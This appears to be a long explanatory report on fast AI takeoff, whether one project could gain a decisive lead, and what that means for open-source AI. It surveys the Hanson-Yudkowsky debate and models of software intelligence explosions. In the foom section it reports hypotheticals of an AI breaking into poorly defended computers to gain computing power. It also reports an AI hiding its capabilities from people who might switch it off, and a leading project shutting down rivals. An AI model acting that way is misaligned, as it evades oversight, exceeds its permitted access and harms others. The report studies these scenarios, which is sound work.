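# Fast Takeoff, First-Mover Advantage and the Case for Open-Source AI

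## What the question is and the terms it uses

A fast takeoff is a hypothetical period, lasting hours to months, in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. For almost two decades, researchers who take the idea seriously have argued about who would gain the advantage, and whether it would matter if the AI were open source, meaning that its makers had released it for anyone to use, study and change. Who can copy the first project's work matters a great deal if that project would leave all others behind, but if no project can get far ahead, the case for openness is much more like the usual case for open-source software.

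Suppose an AI project publishes everything it makes, including its programs, trained models, data and failed experiments. One of its systems begins to improve itself, and the improved version is better at making the next improvement. The project might pull ahead of its rivals because its system improves faster than anyone can copy it. Rivals might use its code to overtake it, particularly if they have more computers to run it on. Or all the projects might advance together, each adopting the others' improvements as they appear.

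Small versions of this situation already exist. *HyperAgents* (2026), which Meta published in March and lists as open source, describes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that rewrite themselves. The design builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine, which starts with a single coding agent, generates and tests variants, and keeps an archive of variants from which later ones can start. This works for coding because rewriting an agent is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself. To extend the idea beyond coding, *HyperAgents* puts the part that does the task and the part that writes the next agent into one editable Python program, so the system can change how it improves itself as well as how it does the task.

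In a simple software feedback loop, AI improves the algorithms that AI runs on, and the better AI improves them further, while the hardware stays the same. Such a loop could speed up, slow down or stall. If it speeds up enough, growth becomes superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Ben Goertzel, who founded the open-source project OpenCog, writes in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* that his team's agents revise their own code and architecture. He is promoting his own system there, and he says it does not yet outperform the big companies' models. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, he describes a 2026 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as a person across most intellectual work). He met many people there who had collected papers from the internet, including his, and set their agents to build a working AGI from them.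 Whether or not those attempts succeed, people no longer need much of a team to take a project's ideas and pursue them on their own.

### What openness covers

Training an AI model mostly means adjusting a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights or parameters. A model has open weights if anyone can download those numbers and, with enough computing power, run or adapt the model. The developer may still keep the training data, training code and methods private.

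Open source is a stricter standard than open weights. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition lists four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To provide them, a developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data itself need not always be public because, according to the Initiative, it matters for studying a model but practitioners do not necessarily use it to modify one. Some projects, such as Marin, which began at Stanford, publish the data too. In *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*, Google lists the project's first models, data, code and tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces a model can process) as released under one permissive licence.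 In its fullest sense, open-source AI means public code, weights, data and methods.

Open development means publishing code, ideas and results promptly while the work is going on, and not only a finished model. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016), the first long analysis of the subject, uses "openness" mainly in this sense. Marin is again the clearest current example. In August 2026 it began training a model with 535 billion parameters. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) points readers to public pages that document the architecture, the data and the expected results, and to a dashboard that tracks the run. Open Athena, the organisation that now houses Marin, reports in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) that the team publicly predicted the model's score on a standard benchmark before training finished. A rival who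 follows open development can take a good idea months before the finished model's weights are released, perhaps before the originator has had any use from it.

Even these three terms are too coarse for some purposes. Bostrom treats openness as a set of separate choices about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and organisational goals, each of which is a matter of degree. A lab that publishes all its papers could still be more open, for instance by putting webcams and microphones in its offices so that outsiders could follow research conversations, or by hiring out its staff to other groups. The choices also differ in their effects. Publishing source code helps rivals build similar systems, while disclosing what a system can do gives governments and the public time to prepare, even if the code stays private. Sharing safety techniques may help with the control problem,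 which is how to make an advanced AI do what its developers intend.

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, took up the same point and divided the information into technical (papers, data, code) and strategic (goals, forecasts, who sits on the ethics board). Within the technical category, she suggested that a developer could publish the code that specifies a system's goals, so that the public can check it, and withhold the code that makes the system good at achieving them. She also thought papers and data were less dangerous to share than code, because rebuilding a program from a paper was hard. That was a fair judgement in 2016, but it is weaker now that people give stacks of papers to coding agents.

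Companies make each of these choices separately. Reflection AI's *Make intelligence open and accessible to all* promises open weights, published research and open-source software tools, but makes no such promise about training data. Licences for open-weight models also vary, sometimes within one company's range. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, notes that Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of its Qwen 3.8-Max model under a permissive licence, while the licence for the 2.4-trillion-parameter version restricts commercial use.

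Diffusion is the spread of ideas and techniques between projects, whether by publication, staff moves, imitation, sale or theft, and closing a project does not fully prevent it. Distillation is a form of diffusion that needs no access to a model's weights. A developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Tom's Hardware, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026. Open and closed projects therefore differ in how fast their ideas and techniques spread, and secrecy is more reliable for delaying that spread than for preventing it.

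### Four claims that people run together

The worry that one AI project could take over the world's future rests on four claims.

1. Takeoff is fast. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff, or hard takeoff, is over too soon for institutions to respond.
2. Takeoff happens inside one project. When a fast takeoff happens inside a single project that starts small and ends up more capable than the rest of the world, the usual names are foom, in the sense the economist Robin Hanson gives the word, and local takeoff.
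3. The leader keeps its lead. For this there must be a first-mover advantage: a benefit from arriving first that later arrivals cannot remove by copying or catching up.
4. The leader can dominate. A lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else is a decisive strategic advantage.

Any of these can hold without the others. Suppose a laboratory publishes a training method that makes AI improve tenfold in a month, and twenty companies adopt it within days. Takeoff is fast and governments have no time to react, but no single project wins. Or suppose a closed laboratory makes the same discovery alone and pulls far ahead in March, but thieves steal its weights in April. Takeoff is fast and local, but the lead lasts only a few weeks.

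A slow takeoff can also have a leader whom nobody catches. A company might improve its models at an ordinary pace for twenty years and stay half a year ahead throughout, because each year's profits pay for more chips than its competitors can afford. The gap between American and Chinese models is a loose parallel. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models months behind American ones. The American lead belongs to several competing companies, and a year is a short time, but the gap has persisted without any sudden leap.

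Whether a lasting lead amounts to dominance depends partly on how one measures the lead. The lag is the time a follower needs to reach a capability the leader already has. The capability gap is the difference in ability between them at a given time. If the lag stays at three months and ability doubles once a year, the leader is always about 19 per cent ahead. If ability doubles every month, the same lag makes the leader eight times as capable. These figures are only illustrative, because there is no agreed unit of AI ability, but they show how two people can look at the same steady lag and disagree about whether the leader is pulling away.

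Dominance does not require a long lead either. Hibbard pointed out in *Open Source AI*, a paper discussed below, that the owner of AI can use it to stop others from developing it, much more so than with nuclear or biological weapons. A leader who is only a few weeks ahead might do this.

Goertzel's recent essay comes close to making this separation. He asks separately how sudden takeoff is, whether someone can take a copy of the system and run it alone, and whether a large network of contributors keeps outpacing any breakaway copy. But he also writes that being first in a gradual takeoff brings only a business and status advantage, whereas being first in a sudden one could mean controlling the whole future. This inference is too quick, because a sudden leap gives control only if it stays inside one project and nobody copies it in time, and his essay leaves those conditions to the other questions.

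Openness affects some of the four claims more than others. Bostrom argues that if every developer has the same algorithms, or even the same source code, they differ mainly in their access to computing power and data. That makes it harder for a takeoff to stay inside the project that started it. But whoever has the most computing power could run the published code at the largest scale, so publication might move the lead to someone else without shrinking it.

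### Where the debate came from

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, presented his paper at the workshop of the 2008 AGI conference, AGI-08. At the same workshop, David Hart and Goertzel introduced OpenCog, a free software framework for building AGI, first released that January. Hibbard argued that an open design would discourage corruption among the people who control AI, let many people search for errors and encourage political cooperation. He answered the objection from hard takeoff by arguing that progress would be gradual up to human level, and that years or even decades might then pass before any intelligence explosion, because brains need time to learn from the world. He still expected the race to have a winner, and predicted that it would be democratic governments using an open design, since they had more resources than anyone else. That forecast looks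 wrong in 2026, when private companies are ahead.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, also leaned towards openness, though they granted that nobody could weigh the arguments rigorously. They worried that malevolent groups might fork an open project (copy it and develop it in their own direction), and they wanted the early stages of self-improvement to go slowly, with people closely involved. The question reached a much wider public in December 2015, when OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit that would encourage its researchers to publish papers and code and would share any patents, partly because its founders saw widely held AI as a defence against misuse by a few. Encouraging publication was not a promise to release everything, and OpenAI later published GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed and then returned to open weights with gpt-oss,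 as @IT recounts.

In December 2026 the strongest models are closed. The best open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts it about three months behind the best public models, though laboratories may have stronger private ones. Fully open development is further behind. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, places a recent Marin model nine to fifteen months behind open-weight models of similar size.

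This report covers two questions. If AI can improve itself quickly, could a single open-source project get so far ahead that no rival could catch up, even one that has its code? And if being first brings no large or lasting advantage, how does that change the case for releasing AI openly?

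## Whether one small project could outgrow the rest of the world

Most of the argument over whether a foom could happen goes back to 2008, when Hanson debated it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on a blog they shared. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the posts together with a transcript of a live debate from 2011. Yudkowsky expected a foom. Hanson thought it quite unlikely, and in 2017 he spelled out what would have to happen:

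1. One AI system and its small supporting team start with resources and abilities that are tiny on a global scale.
2. The team finds a big innovation in the system's architecture (its basic design), and performance improves greatly. Hanson also allows for a natural threshold, past which a larger system becomes far more able than its size would suggest.
3. The improved system helps the team to find several more such innovations quickly.
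4. Meanwhile everyone else, including rival AI projects, improves much less.
5. The system becomes better than the rest of the world put together at one key task, which is either taking resources from others or making itself smarter.
6. It uses that advantage to gather resources until it is more powerful than the rest of the world economy. All of this takes hours to months.

Someone can accept part of this list and still doubt foom, as Hanson does. He thinks machines will eventually do nearly every mental task better than people, and he has predicted that an economy run by machines would double in size every month to every year. But he thinks law, competition and politics can restrain any one company as long as many companies share in that growth. A believer in foom has to think that a project that starts small can become better at improving itself than all other projects combined, which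 is much harder than beating the nearest rival.

### Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff

Many of Yudkowsky's arguments are reasons to expect AI to improve quickly. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that a software feedback loop should either die out quickly or explode, because a gentle climb would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely. One reader objected that the simple equation for compound growth in his essay allows any growth rate, so growth between slow and explosive is not confined to a narrow range. The objection seems right about that equation, but Yudkowsky was relying on a more complicated chain of processes that feed into one another, and he admitted that he could not do the mathematics for it.

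Yudkowsky also answered the objection that a tiny team has too little computing power. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors is improving so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then breaks into poorly defended computers on the internet or rents a bigger cloud. Ten thousand times the computing power might make it only ten times as fast at finding improvements, but that would still cut fifty years to five. Every later improvement would also run on the larger hardware, so the next ones would come sooner. Yudkowsky compared this to adding uranium to a pile until the chain reaction sustains itself. He thought extra hardware could push a system that was already improving slowly into runaway improvement, but not that it would rescue a stupid design.

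He found another reason in human evolution. Humans share about 95 per cent of their DNA with chimpanzees, and the gross anatomy of their brains is similar, yet humans do things that chimpanzees cannot do at all. General intelligence might therefore have a threshold at which a few last changes to a decent design make it enormously better. He called this only a light suggestion, because many changes could have accumulated over the several million years of evolution that separate the species. He put more weight on the point when an AI understands AI theory as well as human researchers do, because it could then redesign everything about itself.

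Yudkowsky discussed why the gains would stay within one project in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", an essay in the Hanson-Yudkowsky collection. He argued that AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. Even if two AIs had identical source code, the concepts they each formed on first seeing an apple would in effect be in different languages. The barrier would be much higher between AIs of different designs. A programmer who started a chess program in 2008 could download a database of games but could not buy a ready-made understanding of chess.

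Yudkowsky thought the same was true of improvements to code, because an AI can change its own code much more easily than it can sell the change to another AI that runs on different code. Sufficiently clever AIs could explain abstract ideas to one another, and each could work out its own version. But an AI that can do this can already do AI research, and he expected its takeoff to have started before then.

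Yudkowsky (2013) returned to the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with two comparisons. China's economy was growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia's at about 3 per cent, because China was catching up by importing knowledge others had already produced. Chimpanzees never caught up with early humans, because the genes behind better human brains did not pass to them. An AI project that falls behind may therefore catch up as China did or stay behind as the chimpanzees did, depending on what it can take from the leader.

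Yudkowsky then sketched an extreme version of each outcome. In the local one, there are few leading projects, they publish little, their designs are incompatible, and progress at the end is so fast that a seven-day lead lets the leader shut down its rivals. In the global one, there are a great many similar AIs, owners earn more by selling innovations than by hoarding them, and projects that fall behind can easily catch up. He leaned towards the local version, mainly because he expected the returns on self-improvement to be so large that little else would matter. As an example, which even he did not find plausible, he imagined a simple trick that gave its finder superintelligence within five seconds. The runner-up would be unlikely to discover it in that time. He also granted that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms. This and Hanson's arguments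 had moved him towards thinking a shared takeoff "not completely unthinkable".

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the local scenario to a much larger audience. It plots a single project's ability as a curve that rises past the level of one person and on to the level of humanity combined. Somewhere on the curve is the crossover, the point after which most further improvement comes from the system's own work rather than its developers'. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting minutes to years was more likely than one lasting decades. Unless the projects had joined forces beforehand, he expected one to go through the transition alone and gain a decisive strategic advantage. He compared the likely delay between projects to the years or decades between one country's first nuclear weapon or rocket and the next country's. If AI projects are spaced like that, a takeoff of a few weeks would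 end long before the second project reached the same stage.

Bostrom's chart shows humanity's ability as a flat line at its present level. Hanson took this to mean that the project shares nothing and that everyone else's tools barely improve while the project's ability grows. This is premise 4, and Hanson complained that the book assumed it without arguing for it.

### Hanson's objections and the replies

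Hanson mainly asked Bostrom how one small project could innovate so much faster than the whole world, when the rest of the world is already innovating as hard as it can. He did not think a brilliant design would be enough, because in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) added that older researchers mostly see new architectures as rearrangements of old ones, and that successes tend to come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. He thought the debate depended on how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. A single team might leap ahead by finding one of a few huge insights, but if there are thousands of small ones, no team will find most of them.

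Hanson's favourite example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would help them build still better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a head start on such a general technology, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky answered that competitors differ greatly in how much their products can improve their own design. Engelbart's team had better tools but the same brains, whereas an AI could improve its own ability to make improvements. This difference is real, and it limits what we can infer about AI from Engelbart's failure.

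Hanson next objected that intelligence is not a single thing a team could improve. He uses the word to mean being good at many mental tasks, which takes many separate, well-tuned modules. A system that innovates better than the rest of the world would therefore need better versions of thousands of modules, which is more work than a small project can do. He imagined someone in the year 1000 hearing that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and using it to dominate his town, but real industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a later version of the argument, in which Hanson likens brains to cities and economies, where having many capable parts matters more than the overall plan.

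Yudkowsky agreed that a mind has many parts, but he thought they depend on each other too closely to develop separately. He found an AI that could do only biology research almost as hard to imagine as an economy that could make only toasters. So he did not expect a world of narrow AIs that trade services and match a person only collectively.

The same disagreement returned a decade later, this time about deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks. Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, quotes the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who argued that a system trained as a whole usually ends up beating one that people assemble from designed parts. Hanson replied that even the best learned systems have a lot of structure and that broader ones will need more. They may both be right, since a network can develop many specialised parts in training that nobody designed. But that weakens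 the blacksmith argument, because if a better training method improves thousands of modules at once, a project does not need a separate invention for each one.

A team that finds an improvement in software usually sells access to it, which pays for the next project and lets everyone else build on the improvement. A team that keeps its work secret gives up that income, while better software and cheaper hardware help its rivals too. Yudkowsky's answer was that nobody sells a discovery that is worth more to keep. If a project can exploit its discovery fully before anyone else finds it, no buyer can offer enough. This holds for a takeoff that lasts days, but a project that needs years and outside money will have to show customers or investors something along the way, and rivals can learn from it.

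Hanson also read the chimpanzee comparison differently. He thought humans won because they could pass on what they learned through culture, which has little effect until there is enough of it and a large effect after that. Chimpanzees could not copy this. Farming and industry also changed the world, but the people who adopted them later could copy the first and still gain a lot. Hanson attributed the difference to information leaking more easily by then, partly because people shared more standards. He also listed factors that let one competitor get far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky agreed with all of them and added a few, including how much the competitors' designs differ.

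A reader of *Debating Yudkowsky* pointed out that, even if Hanson is right about small insights, the first AI to surpass the best human AI researcher might have ten or a hundred times as many useful ideas a week, and these would add up. But the AI has to outproduce all other researchers combined. Ten thousand researchers who each have a hundredth as many ideas as the best one would together match an AI that has a hundred times as many. However, a project can copy the AI as often as its computers allow, so the number of copies it can run may matter more than how brilliant each one is.

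### How quickly ideas travel

Suppose the rest of the world finds a hundred useful improvements a month and a small project finds one. If everyone publishes, everyone has a hundred and one. If the small project reads everyone else's work and hides its own, it has a hundred and one and the others have a hundred, a lead of only 1%. To pull far ahead, the project has to find more improvements than all the others combined and keep them secret. If its discoveries leak after a week, the others will keep up with it if it needs a year to reach that rate, but it can pull ahead of them if it needs only a weekend.

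Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly ideas spread between projects compared with how quickly one project improves on its own. Hanson expects ideas to spread quickly and any one project to improve slowly, while Yudkowsky expects the opposite. Arguments about speed alone or secrecy alone cannot settle this. It also matters whether rival systems have similar designs, because a project benefits from another's idea only if its own system can use it.

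Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears?*, raised the same doubts by arguing that foom needs three rare things at once: a very large single advance, an advance that improves abilities across the board, and a powerful technology that one project keeps secret for long. A reader pointed out that the first two tend to come together, because an AI's discovery of how to improve itself would be both. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each has a chance of one in ten. The chance of all three is one in a thousand if they are independent, but one in a hundred if the first two always come together. The need for secrecy then does the most to keep the odds down, and secrecy is also the condition that people can most easily change.

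### Christiano's case for continuous progress

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later argued against sudden change in a debate with Yudkowsky, which Alexander (2022) summarises in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. World output now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano predicts that it will double within some four-year period before it ever doubles within a single year. He reasons that people who can build something remarkable can usually build a slightly worse but still valuable version a little earlier, so there should be AI that is mediocre at improving AI before there is AI that is great at it. If he is right, foom gets harder, because by the time one company built a great self-improver, many others would already be using mediocre ones to improve faster. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

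Yudkowsky replied that progress can look smooth on a graph drawn afterwards and still take everyone by surprise. Regulation could keep useful AI out of the economy until it is too late to matter, and an AI that expected people to switch it off could hide how capable it was. Some inventions, like the atomic bomb, also have no useful weaker version. He pointed again to chimpanzees and humans, but Christiano had a good answer. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a lot of unused ability. AI companies do look for useful abilities, so they will seldom miss an easy tenfold improvement. Yudkowsky granted that this would change the shape of the curve but did not agree that it made smooth progress the likely course. Alexander ended up thinking that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight.

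### What has happened since 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky both made guesses that can now be checked. In 2008 Hanson admired Cyc, a huge database of facts about the world that people had entered by hand, and he expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge of the real world. Yudkowsky was right. The AI systems that matter today are general learners, and they take nothing from Cyc. Hanson also thought that software copies of human brains were slightly more likely to come first than other kinds of AI, and there is no sign of that. He looks badly wrong on timing too. As late as 2014 he wrote that software might rival human abilities "in centuries". In 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk, since people would know more later.

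Hanson liked Cyc because he believed that a capable AI would need to know an enormous amount. That belief has held up better than Cyc itself. Language models did need an enormous amount of human writing, but nobody had to type it in as logical statements.

The clearest success for Yudkowsky's view was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used nothing people had worked out about how to play well, and it became stronger than the versions that had. Yudkowsky said it showed how fast a system can gain ability even without improving its own design. Hanson (2018), in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?*, replied that one big earthquake should not much change your estimate of how big earthquakes usually are. He suggested looking at citations instead. The distribution of citations across papers is nearly the same in most fields, once you divide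 each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. If AI research moved in unusually big jumps, its citations ought to be unusually concentrated in a few papers.

This is a reasonable test of ordinary progress but a weak test of foom. Hanson himself noted that citations might follow a paper's rank within its field, which would make every field look alike however uneven its progress. Foom also needs only one enormous jump, which years of ordinary data could easily miss. AlphaGo Zero is limited evidence too, because most research doesn't give the quick and certain feedback that Go does. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could play itself millions of times and get a definite result each time.

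Hanson has a better record than Yudkowsky on whether projects can use each other's ideas. The many designs Yudkowsky saw at conferences in 2008 have mostly given way to neural networks, especially transformers. An improvement to transformers can help with text, speech and images, and any laboratory that hears of it can try it. Developers also routinely build on networks that others have trained. They can combine two models by averaging their weights, as long as both started from the same trained model. Yudkowsky's apple problem remains, because language models from separate training runs cannot simply swap what they know. Developers still train most new ones from scratch. But distillation avoids much of the problem, because one model can learn from another's answers without anyone translating the other model's internal concepts.

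The assumption that the project could be tiny has held up worst. During the debate, Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as clever as a person could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. Instead, AI developers used more and more computing power, beginning in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network that owed much of its success to graphics processors. These let its makers train a far larger network than they otherwise could have. Over the following eight years, the computing power used in machine-learning runs doubled roughly every six months. Hanson's claim that AI advances when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale describes this period quite well.

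Yudkowsky has since suggested that researchers use so much computing power because they are not clever enough to manage with less. He may be right, and a capable AI might find a method that needs much less. But people would first have to build that AI with the methods they know now, which need a lot of computing power. So if a takeoff starts inside one project, it will probably be a company or government programme with an enormous budget rather than a few people with a clever idea.

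Foom could still happen with a large company in place of the small team. But even the biggest AI company is small next to the world economy, and its AI would have to out-research everyone else's combined. Its rivals also have large computers and know many of the same methods, and so far no company has pulled far ahead of the others. This is more or less what Hanson would predict, but it is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, who expected the real acceleration to begin once an AI could do AI research for itself.

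## How fast AI could speed up AI research

AI systems now do part of the research at every leading AI laboratory, and several researchers have tried to estimate how much faster progress would go if AI did all of it.

The software feedback loop runs on the chips a laboratory already owns. When AI systems find a better way to train or run models, models need less computing power to reach the same level of ability. The laboratory can then run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and they find the next improvements sooner. Better chips would also help, but they take years to design and manufacture, while a laboratory can use a better model almost as soon as it has one.

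Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. The leading companies now employ thousands. OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of AI research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate counts as one researcher's working day. The calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's models, and nobody knows whether that is true.

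Even with a workforce that large, progress might not keep accelerating. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one tends to take more work than the last. Progress accelerates only if the workforce grows faster than the work gets harder.

### When the loop speeds up

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compare these two effects using a number, r, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency means how much AI work the same chips can do, and cumulative effort means all the research done on the problem so far. Suppose a field has had 1,000 researcher-years of work. If the next 1,000 make its software four times as efficient, which is two doublings, r is 2. If they make it only 1.74 times as efficient, r is 0.8.

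If A is efficiency and K is cumulative research effort, then by the definition of r, A is proportional to K^r. K therefore has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for A to double, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If AI does all the research, the amount done each month is proportional to A, so research also proceeds twice as fast as it did during the previous doubling. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

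At r = 1 the two effects cancel and efficiency doubles at a steady rate. Below 1, progress slows down, and above 1 it speeds up. If the first doubling takes six months, the results are:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for five doublings (32-fold) | Time at which the series ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 3.6 years | never |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 years | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.0 years | 4.6 years |
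| 2 | 0.71 | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |

The last column gives the total time for infinitely many doublings. When each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion, the total is finite. It equals the length of the first doubling divided by one minus the ratio of each doubling's length to the one before. For r = 1.2 that is 0.5 / (1 − 0.89), or about 4.6 years, at which point efficiency would be infinite. No real process reaches that point, because a chip can do only so much useful work, r falls below 1 as good ideas run out, and training and testing a new system always takes some time.

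The early doublings matter more, and they are less dramatic than the last column suggests. With r = 1.2, it takes almost four years and a rise in efficiency of about 65,000-fold before doublings take less than a month. With r = 2, it takes about a year and a half and a 64-fold rise. These times also depend on the length of the first doubling, which r does not determine. If millions of AI researchers replaced a few thousand people and research immediately went ten times as fast, every time in the table would be a tenth as long, and the whole series for r = 1.2 would take less than six months. A takeoff that lasts months therefore requires a high r or a large initial jump in research speed.

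### How long one trip round the loop takes

The formula above assumes that every improvement immediately helps all the AI researchers, but a laboratory first has to design, train and test a new system. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time". In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he argues that it makes the most extreme kind of growth much harder to achieve than earlier models implied.

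That extreme is growth towards a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve would reach infinity. In earlier models, the speed of improvement was usually proportional to some power of A. (Ord uses the letter r for this power, so his r differs from the one in the table.) Growth is exponential if the power is exactly 1, and the curve has a vertical asymptote if the power is even slightly higher. These models therefore can't produce growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

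Other equations make A eventually overtake every ordinary exponential while staying finite on every date. If the speed of improvement is proportional to A multiplied by its own logarithm, for example, A becomes a double exponential, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially. Ord suggests that this could happen if AI researchers help one another a little, so that each becomes more productive in proportion to the logarithm of their number. With smooth, continuous improvement, only a narrow range of equations behaves this way, and he would have treated it as a footnote.

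Each trip round the loop takes time and adds a finite amount to A, so A normally stays finite. For A to reach infinity by a certain date, the loop would have to complete infinitely many trips before then. That can happen if the trips take a year, six months, three months and so on, because those times add up to two years, but not if they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, because that total grows without limit. Ord proves that a vertical asymptote requires only that the generation times, meaning the time each trip takes, add up to a finite total and that A keeps rising past every limit. Even small, equal gains per trip therefore produce an asymptote if the trips shorten fast enough, but no finite gain per trip is large enough to produce one otherwise.

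Ord doubts that generation times can shrink towards zero. An AI can rewrite its scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks, in seconds, but the gains are limited while the model stays the same. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and replacing the machines that make the most advanced chips could take decades. He therefore thinks a plausible explosion would begin with exponential growth at human speed, accelerate as AI shortens the loop, settle into a much faster exponential once the loop cannot get shorter, and finally level off.

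AI could improve very quickly even if each generation takes some minimum time to develop. If each generation takes three months, and successive generations multiply efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16, efficiency rises about a thousandfold in a year without any vertical asymptote. Ord also points out that if AI merely made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would arrive every year, even though the curve kept its old shape. For governments, how much happens in the first year or two matters more than whether the curve has an asymptote.

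It is also hard to tell from early data which kind of growth is under way. If monthly growth went from 10 per cent to 20, then 30, and kept rising by 10 points a month, the curve would never reach infinity, though it might look as if it were approaching an asymptote. A measured r above 1 is evidence that growth is accelerating now, but much weaker evidence of how far the acceleration will go.

### Estimates of r

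The newest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is barely above the threshold. It divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The main measure of efficiency is how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed score on a graduate-level science test has fallen, which other researchers inferred from the prices of open-weight models. Tadepalli pools this with three estimates of training efficiency and gets growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Research effort, measured by staff numbers at leading laboratories, grew about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale the ratio is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The science-test figure alone would have given about 1.36, so the result depends a good deal on the choice of measure.

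Tadepalli also drops the assumption that AI does all the research. This adds a second condition, that AI must keep taking over more kinds of work as well as doing its present work more efficiently. If AI writes code a million times faster but people still have to choose the experiments, choosing them soon takes up nearly all the time. Tadepalli measures AI's progress with the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and about 46 per cent of that growth came from better software. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. The central estimate puts the ratio for this condition at 3.45, well above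 the required 1, but the interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22, so the pace could be too slow.

In simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random, both conditions held 49 per cent of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on past data and on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The simulations are more useful for showing that the growth rate of efficiency matters most. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth accelerated, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did.

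Earlier estimates fall on both sides of 1. According to Tadepalli, Erdil and colleagues got 0.83 from computer chess, while Ho and Whitfill got 1.26 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a central value of 1.2. Most of the intervals around these estimates include 1.

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results from three fields to get an r of about 1.4. Starting from software that doubles in training efficiency every 4.5 months, they calculate that fully automated research would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. The time is this short partly because, in their model, doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast. Models of this kind usually assume that it makes research less than twice as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's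 work. If doubling the researchers exactly doubled the speed, the same r would give a tenfold acceleration in about 23 months.

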